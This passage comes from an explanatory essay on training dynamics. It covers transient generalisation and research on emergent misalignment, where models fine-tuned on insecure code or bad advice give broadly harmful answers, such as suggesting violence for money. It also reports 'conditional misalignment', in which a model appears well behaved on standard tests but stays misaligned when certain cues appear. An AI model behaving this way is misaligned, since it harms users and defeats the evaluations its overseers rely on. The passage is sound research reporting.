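After 2,500 training steps, this network could handle new urns. By 22,500 steps it had lost the ability, although the data, architecture and optimizer had stayed the same. Earlier researchers had observed this loss, known as transient generalisation, and Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced it. A network that learns well from its prompts at one point in training may therefore lose that ability with further training.

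Grokking happens in the opposite order, with memorising first. In modular addition, memorising and generalising both fit the training pairs perfectly, so the network ends up with the more efficient solution. With urns, though, memorising fits the training sequences better because they come from a limited set.

If adding more urns doubled C and halved ΔL, the change of strategy in the example would come after 160,000 steps instead of 10,000. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the delay would grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did, although the last two networks took even longer than predicted. When there are so many tasks that the two strategies give almost the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the change may not happen in any practical training run. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift away from the generalising strategy, whereas Allan Raventós and colleagues had concluded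 that, with enough tasks, more training only brings a network closer to it.

Wider networks memorised more, which the formula reproduces with a smaller β. But because β is fitted to each width, the formula describes the effect of width and doesn't predict it. The researchers also had to know both strategies in advance, and natural text doesn't come from a countable list of urns. So for a new language model, the theory gives only tendencies: generalisation should last longer with varied data and end sooner in a larger network. In the small networks, unlike in the other cases here, the theory does predict individual outputs, including the probability of red after a given sequence.

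### One bad lesson that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is puzzling because the model could have fitted the training data just as well by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before.

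Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the general solution with the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. The general solution was much easier to reach by those measures, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

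The explanation has the same form as circuit efficiency in grokking, except that it depends on the size of the change to the weights. Noise should also dislodge a solution less easily if small disturbances hardly raise its loss. The general solution may have an advantage because giving bad advice only about medicine requires the same change as giving bad advice about everything, plus a way to switch it off on other topics.

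Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could steer training away from the general solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it, which might have pushed training into a different minimum. No run produced a substantially better-behaved model than another run with a similar or higher training loss. That fits the claim that the general solution is hard to avoid. But changing the schedule is a mild intervention, and Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the runs reached the same minimum or several minima that all cause the problem.

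Later work has reproduced the effect, but not consistently across models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to 27% of questions outside the training subject after medical or sports training, and 35% after financial training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. They also found that larger models were more susceptible.

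Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its misbehaviour increased. They scored each model by the increase in its rate of misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so a model that went from misbehaving in 10% of answers to 55% would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tests. Qwen3.8 may have scored low because the fine-tuning could change attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. They trained each model only once on each dataset.

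An efficiency explanation can accommodate such differences, because the most efficient solution should depend on the model and on which weights fine-tuning can change. But then we can't use a measurement on one model to predict how the next will behave. A good test would be to measure the efficiency and stability of both solutions in a model that resists the effect, such as Qwen3.8.

A single general solution is also doubtful. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared nearly the same direction of misalignment in their activations. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), but found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from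 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in a different format without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by about half on average. A preference for "bad in general" over "bad at this" shouldn't depend so much on format.

Their alternative is that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness. They calculated this after averaging badness over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker.

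This explanation is more useful than the efficiency explanation for predicting where a new model will misbehave, but it doesn't predict individual answers. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average badness of the answers by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale, and distance from the training data didn't reliably predict which tokens would have this effect.

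### Has training finished?

Developers usually stop pretraining when the planned budget runs out, not when the loss stops falling. Wurgaft and colleagues assume, as many researchers do, that the loss after N steps is about

L∞ + A/N^α

where L∞ is a floor that training approaches but never reaches. If α were 0.3, training for twice as long would close only 19% of the remaining gap, and training for ten times as long would close half of it. On this curve, there is no point at which training has settled.

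Large language models are therefore probably not at a minimum of their pretraining loss. (Their incomplete neural collapse is weaker evidence for this, because Abrahao thinks more training wouldn't complete it.) How much this matters depends on the explanation. The hallucination theorem requires the loss to be level in only one direction. The effect of likely answers doesn't require an equilibrium, since a half-trained model should already favour common text. But incomplete training matters for in-context learning, because the length of training can decide which strategy the network uses.

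Emergent misalignment also seems to depend on how long a model is trained. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. With medical data, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. If fine-tuning eventually leads to the general solution, many fine-tuned models may not have reached it yet.

Post-training adds another problem because it changes the equilibrium that training moves towards. On a simple cipher, o1 was much less accurate when the correct answer was unlikely text. The drop should have been smaller if o1 had reached an equilibrium of its training to reason, and if that training rewarded correct answers whatever their wording. This suggests that its behaviour still depended on its training history. McCoy and colleagues mention another possibility, that any system which generates text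 by prediction will favour likely text, even in its reasoning.

An equilibrium of the final objective shouldn't depend on earlier training, so one test for the effect of history is to train models on the same material in different orders. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternating between bad and good financial advice when training Qwen2.5-14B. They found that much of the apparent effect of history depended on the length of the answers. In the initial experiments, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 examples of good advice repaired the model, and further bad advice then had little effect. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

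However, ordinary tests can miss the effects of earlier training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies, including further training on good examples. After each one, a model could look well behaved on standard questions but still be as badly misaligned as before when the prompt contained certain cues. A developer who tested such a model without those cues would wrongly conclude that the new training had replaced the old behaviour.
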